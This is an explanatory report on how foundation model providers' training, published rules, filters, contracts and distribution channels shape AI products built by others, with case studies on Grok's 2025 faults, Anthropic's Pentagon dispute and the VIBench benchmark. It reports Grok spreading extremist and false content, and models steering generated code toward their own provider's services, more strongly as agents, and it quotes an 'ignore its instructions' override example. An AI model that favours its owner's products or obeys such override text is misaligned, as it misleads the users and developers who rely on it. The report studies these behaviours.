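# Vertical Integration of Foundation Model Providers and Control over Downstream AI Behavior

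## Who supplies the models, who reaches the users, and what control means

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that many other firms adapt to their own uses. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so most firms that sell AI products rent a model from one of a few providers. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant three. Some companies that train models also own the search engines, phone systems, messaging apps and office software where people come across AI. Such a company could influence both which AI products people get to use and how the AI inside those products behaves.

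### One question, from the phone to the data center

Suppose a startup sells an app that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. As is usual for such products, the startup writes code that sends requests to someone else's model instead of training its own. A patient with high blood pressure opens the app on a phone and asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen.

The patient found the app through a distribution channel, the route by which an AI product reaches its users. Here the channel is the phone's operating system and its app store. The company that owns them, not the startup, decides whether the store carries the app, which assistant comes preinstalled, and which one answers when the user holds down a button. The startup may also have to pay the store a fee. Google's app store has charged developers between 15% and 30%, according to Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust &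 AI supply chains*, a survey of the market in 2024.

The app is the application layer, and it belongs to the startup, whose engineers designed the screens and chose what the app stores about each patient. Before passing the question on, the app adds text to it, perhaps the patient's list of medicines, along with standing instructions known as a system prompt (for example, to recommend a pharmacist whenever two drugs might interact).

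The startup then sends the package to the provider over an API, the interface through which one firm's software uses another's model. According to Stucke and Ezrachi, the developer sends in its own or its users' prompts and receives the model's output, but has no access to the model's code, training data or weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds). The provider also sets the API's price, speed and terms of use, and can end the service.

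The model then writes an answer. Its provider's training has shaped how cautious it is about drugs, how it phrases warnings and which requests it refuses. The startup's instructions can counter these tendencies within limits the provider sets.

This computation happens on specialized chips in a data center that often belongs to yet another company. In 2024, Nvidia made an estimated 80% of these chips, and developers were waiting months for time on rented servers. A cloud company can decide who gets capacity and at what price, but if it sells only computing power, it has no role in deciding what the patient reads about ibuprofen.

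The startup could instead have used a model whose provider publishes its weights. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how Meta did this with its Llama series, which other firms could download, modify and run on their own computers. With a downloaded model, the startup would not need the provider's API, and the provider could not in practice switch off the service or quietly change the model later. The startup would still need chips and the phone. Meta's license also excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, a term meant to keep competing social networks from benefiting.

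### Who owns which layers

A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of supply, in this case the model and the products or channels that use it. Stucke and Ezrachi compare the industry with a market in which every layer has several rivals and no company operates on more than one. Many healthy industries would fail this standard, and integration has ordinary benefits, such as lower costs and parts that fit together. The standard is useful as a baseline for showing how far the largest companies are from it.

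Google has integrated the furthest. In the July *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), its chief executive, described a portfolio of chips, models, data, security and agent platforms "all designed to work together" and said that more than 9 million developers were building with Google's models each month. AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, had passed a billion monthly users. Citing the company's third-quarter results, Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that by October the Gemini app had also passed a billion monthly users and Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute, more than four times the rate a year earlier. The older businesses around the model bring in even more revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives quarterly revenue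 of $30.71 billion for Google Cloud and $63.35 billion for Search and related services.

Anthropic sits close to the other end. It sells its Claude models and applications built on them, and owns no phone system or search engine. Those sales earned it $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports from its share-offering documents that nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that all three compete with it for users. Google and Amazon also supply much of its computing and hold stakes in it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts its computing commitments to those two and Microsoft at $269 billion or more.

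SpaceX integrated vertically by buying xAI, which makes the Grok model, and then Cursor, a coding tool that had let its users choose among many companies' models. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes revenue from leasing computing power to other firms, so it is a poor measure of how many people use Grok.

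| Company | Chips and cloud | Model | Applications and channels | Size, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own chips; Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Chrome, YouTube, Workspace, Gemini app | Rijo: over 1 billion monthly Gemini app users, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Rents computing | GPT series | ChatGPT; acquired apps in coding, finance and health | Rijo: 50% of US prompts across seven assistants, June 2026 |
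| Microsoft | Azure cloud | Own models; investor in OpenAI | Windows, Office, Bing, Copilot | Stucke and Ezrachi: 21% of rented cloud infrastructure worldwide, 2021 |
| Anthropic | Rents computing | Claude | Claude Code, Claude Cowork; no major channel | Xinhua: $33.24 billion revenue, January to September 2026 |
| Meta | Data centers for its own use | Own models, including Llama | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Stucke and Ezrachi: dominant in personal social networks, 2024 |
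| Apple | Chips for its own devices | Models for its own devices | iPhone, App Store, Siri | Stucke and Ezrachi: one of two leading phone operating systems, 2024 |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Data centers, partly leased to others | Grok | X, Cursor | Gerut: $7.6 billion AI revenue, third quarter 2026 |

The last column can't be used to rank the companies, because it mixes users, revenue and shares, and the entries for Microsoft, Meta and Apple are years older than the rest. The OpenAI figure comes from the measurement firm Comscore, which did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. Adding Google's billion Gemini app users to its billion AI Mode users would presumably count many people twice.

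Ownership is also an imprecise measure of control, because a partial stake or a contract can give a company some of the same control. Microsoft did not own OpenAI outright, yet its chief executive said of the partnership, "We are below them, above them, around them," and said Microsoft had the rights and the staff to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The rankings of model developers have also changed quickly. Korinek and Vipra found a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, well ahead of all others in September 2023; a year later 14 companies had surpassed its original version, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Market leadership in phone systems and search engines has changed much less often.

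### Access to users and the behavior of the product

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of how concentration affects human rights in the EU, distinguishes a model provider's power to define acceptable uses from a platform's power to control access to users. A company can hold either power without the other.

A company can control access to users without controlling how a model behaves. If the maker of the patient's phone has its own health assistant and removes the startup's app from the store, the startup loses the patients who use that phone. But its app still gives the same answer about ibuprofen on every other phone, because the phone maker never changed the model. The phone maker might not even own a model. Its assistant might run on one rented from the startup's own provider, and then a patient who switches could get much the same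 caution and the same refusals under a different brand.

Google exercised this power through its terms for Android. Stucke and Ezrachi recount the US government's allegation that phone makers who wanted Google's app store had to preload and feature Google's search engine and browser, and not competitors'. The government made this allegation in a monopolization case that it won. The terms governed what people found on a new phone, but not how a rival search engine worked.

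A provider can control how a model behaves without controlling access to users. Suppose a provider has no app, phone or browser and only rents out its model, which it trains to refuse any question about the lethal dose of a painkiller. Patients using a startup's product get that refusal. So do pharmacists using another firm's reference tool and hospice nurses using a third firm's product, unless the provider lets those two firms relax it. Most of these people have never heard of the provider, and it had no say in which product reached them.

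Anthropic is the real company closest to this, though it also sells applications. Its experience suggests that a provider's written rules bind only as far as the provider can enforce them. In the filing that Nolan describes, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies.

A model provider can also have some power over access, because it can refuse to sell. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a firm about to be bought by a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler, who want the law to forbid such refusals, treat the episode as a dominant supplier's use of a kill switch. One could also see it as an ordinary refusal to supply a competitor. Either way, the episode is evidence about who may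 build on Claude, not about whether Claude's behavior carries over into products built on it.

Counting sellers can mislead in the same way. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's products had 39% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023 and Microsoft's had 30%. The GPT-4 series powered both, so customers choosing between the two companies got the same underlying model behavior, apart from any adjustments Microsoft made.

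A remedy for control over the model can leave control over access to users untouched, and vice versa. If a regulator forces the phone maker to admit every health assistant, patients gain a choice of apps, but the answer about ibuprofen may barely change if all the apps use the same model. If the provider makes its model refuse less, every app that uses it will answer more freely, but the phone maker's own assistant will still be the one that comes installed. Where one company holds both powers, as Google does when its own model answers inside its own search engine, each power still has to be proved separately.

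### The terms and the order of the assessment

Competition lawyers call it self-preferencing when a platform treats its own products more favorably than rivals' products, as when the phone maker lists its own health assistant above the startup's. Foreclosure goes further. The company denies rivals an input or a group of customers, or worsens the terms, so that they compete less well. A provider would be foreclosing an input if it slowed the API for the startup while its own medical app ran at full speed, and the phone maker would be foreclosing customers if it removed the startup's app. Neither practice does much damage unless the layer is a bottleneck, a stage of supply that rivals cannot reasonably replace or avoid. A slow API is a nuisance to a startup that can switch models in an afternoon, but it may put the startup out of business if no other model is good enough at medicine.

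Centralized safety control is a separate issue. It means that one provider or a few set the safety rules for many products. When the provider of the medical assistant's model corrects a dangerous error about drug interactions, every product on that model can benefit at once, including those whose makers never noticed the problem. An error that the provider introduces spreads just as widely. A company may also cite safety as its reason for excluding a rival, in which case the safety and competition questions have to be answered together.

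The assessor has to determine whether a company that owns both a model and products or channels that use it can set the values and behavior of AI across the market, and if so, what to do about it. The assessor first traces how a provider's choices get into products that other firms build, then measures how much of those choices survives there. The next step is to test for market power by examining whether the provider is a bottleneck and whether it would gain by favoring its own products. Past self-preferencing cases can inform these tests, but only within the limits of what they proved. The assessor then weighs the argument that central control makes AI safer and examines any safety reason that a company gives for excluding rivals. Finally, the assessor chooses a remedy aimed at the power that the evidence has established, with some way to check that it works.

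## How a provider's choices reach products built by others

The startup that sells the health app designed its screens and wrote its system prompt, but other companies' decisions also shape what the patient reads about ibuprofen. The model's provider makes most of those decisions. It trains the model, publishes a document on how the model should behave, runs filters on its servers, writes the contract, limits fine-tuning (further training by the customer), and updates or retires the model. The owner of the distribution channel adds its own rules.

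These channels give providers very different amounts of control. A provider has little control if the startup can cancel its choice with one line in the system prompt. It has more if the startup can't override the choice, and more still if the startup can't see the choice or if it can change suddenly, because the startup may then first learn about it from patients.

### Training and the published rules

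Training changes a model's weights, so its effects carry into every product that uses the model. A startup that builds on the model cannot undo these effects through the provider's API.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude models use the constitution's principles during training to criticize and revise their own answers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to generate training data.

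Neither company gets exactly the behavior it describes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls itself "the final authority on our vision for Claude" but warns that Claude might not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for this gap. Training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and cannot cover every situation that users create. A model can also learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A published rule is therefore good evidence of what the provider wants, but an assessor has to test the model to learn what it does.

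OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules, at the top, come only from OpenAI and "cannot be overridden by system messages, developers or users." Most are prohibitions, such as the ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon. System rules also come only from OpenAI, but OpenAI can vary them between products or groups of users, for example by age. The developer's instructions rank next, followed by the user's. Guidelines, at the bottom, are defaults on matters such as style, and the model can drop them when the context suggests it. OpenAI also writes some defaults at the developer and user levels. For a firm like the startup, the basic rule is that models "should obey developer instructions unless overridden by root or system instructions."

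When instructions conflict, the model should discard any that clash with higher-level instructions, then any that a later message at the same level replaces, and follow the rest. Text inside a web page or a quoted document has no authority of its own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a math tutor that gives only hints. If a student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it still gives a hint.

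Developers can read this ranking, but OpenAI may also add system messages to their requests, and it acknowledges that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of those messages. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but that promise covers its own products, such as ChatGPT, not products that other firms build on the API.

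OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will do worse in an open market. Competition would limit OpenAI's own restrictions in the same way only if developers could easily switch to another model.

OpenAI can also rearrange the levels of authority. Until September 2025, what are now root rules had the same authority as system rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two revisions after the October 2025 text, in December 2025 and August 2026. These mainly concern teenagers, questions with false premises, and how models describe their own abilities. The notes mention no further change to the ranking.

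Anthropic's arrangement is similar. It names three "principals" whose wishes Claude must weigh: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its API, and the users. A few hard constraints apply whatever anyone asks, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic can also issue extra guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and it wants Claude "to prioritize complying with them over more general forms of helpfulness." *Claude's New Constitution*, van Riel's guide for engineers, lists what operators may change: tone, length and format, the range of subjects, and the handling of explicit content on suitable platforms.

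OpenAI and Anthropic differ, at least on paper, in how they treat their own interests. A root rule forbids OpenAI's models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or any other model provider. In OpenAI's example, a ChatGPT user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should answer that the free plan may be enough. Legal scholar Yuval Shany reads Claude's constitution as giving Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of users and operators, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Such precedence does not necessarily mean that Claude steers people toward Anthropic's products, and OpenAI's models could still steer people despite the rule.

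### Four requests from the health app

Suppose the startup uses an OpenAI model. The model will answer general questions about ibuprofen and blood pressure without special permission. The startup wants to change four things.

The developer first wants shorter, warmer answers. Tone is a guideline, so one sentence in the system prompt is enough to change it. A patient's writing style can also shift the tone, even if the patient doesn't ask for a change.

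Next, the startup wants the app to give patients a definite answer about whether they can take a medicine. By default, the model should provide medical information with a short disclaimer but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The model should explain that the typical cause is orthostatic hypotension and say when to consult a doctor, but it shouldn't declare that the user has the condition. OpenAI places this default at the developer level, so the startup can remove it with an explicit instruction, but a patient can't remove it by demanding a plain yes or no.

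The startup also plans a section on relationships and wants the model to write erotic stories for it. The model can already explain sex in medical terms, but erotica falls under a system rule that only OpenAI can relax. In October 2025, OpenAI was exploring how to let developers and users generate erotica in age-appropriate settings.

Finally, to keep answers brief, the startup instructs the model never to suggest emergency help to a patient who writes about suicide. This conflicts with a root rule that the model must always advise someone in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The model should disregard the instruction, even if it comes from OpenAI in a system message.

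The startup's product could change if it moved to Claude, even with the same system prompt, because Claude has different limits. If van Riel's account is right, an operator with a suitable platform can switch on the explicit content that OpenAI keeps under its own control. Anthropic may issue its own guidelines on medical advice, so the startup would have to test whether Claude gives the definite answers it wants.

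### Filters, contracts and fine-tuning

A provider can enforce its rules outside the model, using separate software that checks requests and answers as they pass through its servers. OpenAI mentions blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity, and notes that the model often has too little context to make such judgments itself. For instance, a single question about medicines may look harmless until it is read alongside the account's full history. OpenAI also uses automated monitoring to find possible violations of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

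The startup has no control over these filters. It may see that the provider has blocked a request, but it usually can't see the rule or threshold behind the decision. Because the filters are separate from the model, the provider can change them without retraining it. If the app suddenly stops answering a class of questions, a filter change may be the cause, even though the model is the same.

The usage policy is a contract, and it can forbid things that the model will do. Under the Model Spec, a model may write a persuasive speech for a political candidate as long as the speech doesn't target particular people or groups. But OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying with its services. A developer could therefore lose its account for building a campaign tool, even if the model produced campaign material in testing. For the same reason, the health startup can't treat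 a developer-level default in the Model Spec as permission under its contract.

Developers can read the policy before they sign, but they can see little of how the provider enforces it. Enforcement is also incomplete. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breaking customers suggests that a provider may collect money for months from uses it prohibits. When the provider does act, it can close an account immediately, which affects every user of the product, including those who did nothing wrong.

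The provider can also make exceptions for customers it approves. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI offered two access tiers in August 2026 to approved defenders against cyberattacks, for explicitly authorized work. The provider may therefore treat the same request differently depending on which developer sends it.

The startup still depends on the provider if it fine-tunes a hosted model to change what the provider trained it to do. It could collect a few thousand answers written by its pharmacists for the model to imitate, but it would have to send them to the provider, which runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers. The provider decides which models customers may fine-tune and what data it will accept. It can test the finished model and decline to run it, or run it with its filters still in place. The startup can see which options are offered, but it may learn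 little about how the provider screens the data or the result.

### Updates, retirements and the store's rules

A provider's update can change a startup's product without any action by the startup, depending on where the provider makes the change. In January 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt to make ChatGPT's default personality more conversational. That prompt was part of OpenAI's own product. Three weeks later, in February, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.2 Instant model to make its responses more measured in tone. This update was in both ChatGPT and the API, so it was also available to other firms' products. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both places to write fewer long and bullet-heavy answers.

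Providers can change their models quickly, and sometimes by mistake. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. In January 2026, it unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on ChatGPT's "extended" setting, and it did not restore the earlier level until February 4. If OpenAI took more than three weeks to fix its own product, a small developer could easily overlook a subtler change in a model it rents.

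A developer can often protect itself by requesting a fixed version of a model, but only until the provider retires that version. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT, with 30 and 90 days' notice, but left the API unchanged. API customers face retirements too. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* records a notice that the image models DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 would shut down on May 12, 2026, along with OpenAI's advice to move to newer ones. If the health startup's model were retired, the startup would have to test all its medical answers again on a model that behaves differently.

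The owner of an app store, phone operating system or messaging service sets the rules for distributing products through it. The owner can't retrain the startup's model, but it can reject products that behave in ways it doesn't allow. If a store bans health apps that recommend doses, the startup will probably instruct its model not to recommend them, and its patients will get more cautious answers even though the model's provider has changed nothing. This is the main way control over access can become control over behavior. Rules that keep rival assistants off Android or WhatsApp raise the separate question of who may compete there.

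Sometimes the provider also distributes the products that others build on its model. Developers can build "custom GPTs" inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI supplies the model, sets the system rules and runs the service through which people find the product. A developer who leaves ChatGPT to avoid OpenAI's rules also loses access to its users.

| Channel | Who sets it | Can the developer override it? | Can the developer see it? | How fast can it change? |
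|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | Only where the provider has left behavior adjustable | No, only the model's responses | Usually weeks or months |
| Behavior document | Provider | Defaults, yes; root and system rules, no | Mostly, but not every system message | The text in a day; the model only after training |
| Filters | Provider | No | Rarely, except when they block something | Within hours |
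| Usage policy and bans | Provider | No, though large customers may negotiate | The policy, yes; enforcement, mostly no | A ban takes effect at once |
| Fine-tuning limits | Provider | No | The options, yes; the screening, often no | Whenever the provider changes the service |
| Updates and retirements | Provider | Can delay them by using a fixed version | Usually, through announcements | Days for an update; often weeks or months for a retirement |
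| Distribution channel's rules | Owner of the channel | No | The rules, mostly; individual decisions, less so | A removal takes effect at once |

The speeds for filters, bans and removals show how quickly a provider can technically act, but a contract may require more notice. An assessor should also check the table against the particular provider, since a large customer can sometimes get terms that a startup can't.

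### Which products the Grok faults changed

In 2025, xAI had repeated trouble with Grok. The name refers to both a model that other companies can pay to use and a chatbot that answers posts on X, the social network with the same owner. A fault in either the model or the chatbot does not necessarily exist in the other.

In May, Grok began answering questions on unrelated subjects with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the chatbot. When asked about the answers, Grok replied that they came from an instruction in its system prompt, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence. xAI didn't disclose exactly what the employee had changed. The chatbot on X is the only product known to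 have been affected, and it appeared normal again the next day.

The more notorious episode in July, when the bot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler," is better documented. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's account, which begins with a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the update restored an outdated system prompt instruction, which led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and promised to publish the bot's new system prompt.

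In the statement reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model." If so, the fault was in the software around the bot on X, and a company that used Grok through the API with its own system prompt would probably not have been affected. This inference from xAI's account would need checking against an API customer's records.

In the same month, xAI's new model, Grok 4, often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. It also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works," according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

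Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk is more worrying for other developers than the July bot fault. Nobody had told the model to do this, so the tendency apparently came from training. Changing the prompt on X would therefore not help a company that used its own prompt, and that company could have seen the same behavior if it let the model search the web. The July fault was far more offensive, but it is evidence of what xAI can do to people on X and only weak evidence of control over other firms' products.

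### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) began over Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans."

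In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

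The department relied on two separate legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the department remained free after the ruling to choose another provider, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

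Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a risk that the law covers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling still stood on November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

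Even the US military could not make Anthropic remove the two prohibitions from the contract by demanding it, and few downstream developers have nearly as much bargaining power. But Anthropic's refusal did not determine how the military uses AI, because the department could turn to other suppliers. How much a usage policy restricts AI use across the market depends on whether other good models come with looser terms.

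The appeals court's ruling also supports restrictions on defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. A contractor that had built a product for the Pentagon on Claude would have to switch models because of a dispute over terms it had no part in negotiating.

The dispute is poor evidence of how Claude behaves. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove "safety guardrails" from Claude. The phrase could refer to trained refusals, but the prohibitions the court described were in the contract. If asked, Claude might have helped with a task the contract prohibited or refused one it allowed.

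### When the developer has the weights

A developer that downloads a model's weights avoids most of these channels. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which developers can adapt and run on their own machines or through a hosting company. If the health startup runs one of them on its own servers, its patients' questions no longer pass through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI then can't filter the questions, add a system message, close the account, withdraw the model or screen the startup's fine-tuning.

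The ranking of instructions also becomes much less effective. The software around a model labels each message as coming from the system, the developer or the user. When the startup controls that software, it can write its own messages at the system level, which OpenAI reserves for itself on its API. Root rules should still apply to the extent that the model has been trained to follow them regardless of what a system message contains, but the startup can try to undo this by training the model further.

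Unless the startup retrains the model, patients will still get the caution, phrasing and refusals that OpenAI trained into it, and a small company may have neither the skill nor any strong wish to change them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that a behavior document still matters when capable open models exist, because a provider would still want its model to perform well and developers to be able to use it safely. A provider that releases open weights therefore still influences the defaults, but it can't require developers to keep them.

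A license can also impose conditions, such as Meta's exclusion of its largest competitors from using Llama, but the provider has to enforce them in court. The app store's rules apply whichever model the app uses.

Many developers would rent an open model from a hosting company instead of buying chips. The host can then add its own filters and contract terms, so the developer again depends on a supplier. But the developer is in a stronger position than with a closed model, because it can move the same weights to another host and keep the behavior it has tested.

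Independence can delay corrections to the model. If OpenAI discovers that one of its open models gives dangerous advice about two common medicines, it can publish a corrected version, but patients will keep getting the old advice until the startup installs it.

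## Measuring how much of a provider's behavior reaches the final product

A tendency that a provider trains into its model may never reach the patient, because the startup's system prompt, the tools it connects and the conversation can all change the answer. Pass-through is the extent to which the provider's choices still affect the final answer. Measuring it requires a comparison, because an answer that seems to result from those choices may be one that any good model would give.

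Suppose a provider's model refuses 40 of 100 questions about painkiller doses, while three models from unrelated companies refuse 10 on average, a gap of 30 percentage points. The startup then adds its system prompt to all four models. Refusals fall to 22 with the provider's model and stay at an average of 10 with the others. The gap is now 12 points, or 40% of the original. An assessor should report both gaps as well as the ratio, because the ratio means little when the first gap is close to zero, and because a product can also widen a gap.

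The other models need the same tasks, prompts and tools, or the gap will partly reflect those. Even then, the comparison only picks up what sets one provider apart. If every provider's model refuses the same question, the gap is zero, although patients everywhere get the refusal. (Mistakes that all models share escape the test in the same way.)

The most careful measurements so far concern which company's services a model chooses when it writes software. This commercial preference is easier to score than a moral leaning because a program has to name the service it uses.

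### VIBench

Software often relies on outside services, for example to store files or turn speech into text, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others sell competing versions. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark that tests whether models pick their own provider's services more often than unaffiliated models pick them. The paper calls this extra tendency vertical integration bias.

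VIBench has 20 scenarios, such as sending messages between programs or managing passwords, for which several providers offer comparable services. Each scenario contains four small programming tasks. The tests covered ten models affiliated with Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three controls from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known tie to any of the competing services. In direct use, the model answers a prompt with code. The prompt was a plain request, a partial program with gaps to fill, or a request with a list of suitable services. With five answers to each prompt, this came to 15,600 generations.

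A program then searched each answer for signs of particular providers, and an answer that used two providers counted half for each. Two of the researchers labeled 400 answers by hand, and the program matched their final labels in 398 cases. That figure somewhat overstates the program's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same labels to improve it.

The bias is a weighted average of differences:

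VIB = Σ wₛ × (pₛ − cₛ)

Here pₛ is the share of the model's answers in scenario s that use its own provider's services, cₛ is the average share for the three controls, and wₛ is the scenario's share of all the model's answers. For example, a Google model might use Google services in 60% of its answers in one scenario, where the controls average 35%, and in 30% of its answers in another, where the controls average 25%. The differences are 25 and 5 points. If the two scenarios have the same number of answers, the bias is the average of the differences, 15 points. If the first has three times as many answers, the bias is 20 points.

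In the actual data, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in 47% of its direct answers, compared with an average of 28% for the controls. The table lists Catal and colleagues' results for all ten affiliated models, in percentage points.

| Model | Own provider | Direct use | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
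| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

Six of the ten models significantly favored their own provider in direct use, and two significantly disfavored it. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Amazon in 12% of its answers and Google in 45%. So models do not reliably favor their own company's cloud business. Two models from the same company can also differ by more than 20 points.

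The choice of controls also affects the results. Catal and colleagues recalculated them with every combination of the three controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed positive, between 13.3 and 28.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from −10.0 to +4.8, so I would not put much weight on its negative result in direct use.

Listing competing services in the prompt did not reliably reduce bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash's direct bias went from +30.9 points to −3.5, but Nova Pro's rose from +4.9 to +16.8. After correction for multiple tests, none of the differences between prompt formats was statistically significant. Leaving the model's own provider off the list did work, and four models that had chosen it in 26% of direct answers then chose it in under 1%.

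### Agents and early choices

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Catal and colleagues had ten models, seven of them affiliated, build small software projects in 2,000 agent runs. Of the ten files in each project, four repeated the direct tasks, two were helpers, and four did later jobs that did not technically require the same provider.

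All seven affiliated models favored their own provider in this work, and under at least one prompt format, six favored it significantly more than they did in direct use. The largest bias rose from 18.8 to 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias reached 16.3 points, although the model would have passed a test of single answers. Pass-through can therefore exceed 100%, and an assessor who tests only the model on its own may miss a bias that appears in the product.

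Something about working in steps seems to strengthen the tendency to favor one provider, at least in two of the three models tested. The test had the models write all ten files in a single response, without tools, to check whether being asked for ten files was enough to explain the tendency. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 43% of the relevant code, compared with 79% as an agent, and Nova Pro used Amazon in 23%, compared with 70%. GPT-5.4 Mini changed much less, from 44% to 38%.

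Early choices also persisted. The first file used Google in 76% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs, and in those runs Google's share of the four later files was 90.3%. In a messaging project, the later files might translate a customer's text or check it for unsafe content, and a rival's service could do either task just as well.

Some of this persistence is ordinary convenience. In matched cases where the controls had also started with Google, the controls stayed with Google 45% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed 49% of the time, about the same as the 47% for its controls. When the researchers supplied the first file themselves, three models followed that file's provider in 78% of the later work if the provider was their own, but in only 50% if it was a competitor. A developer who corrects the first file by hand therefore solves only part of the problem.

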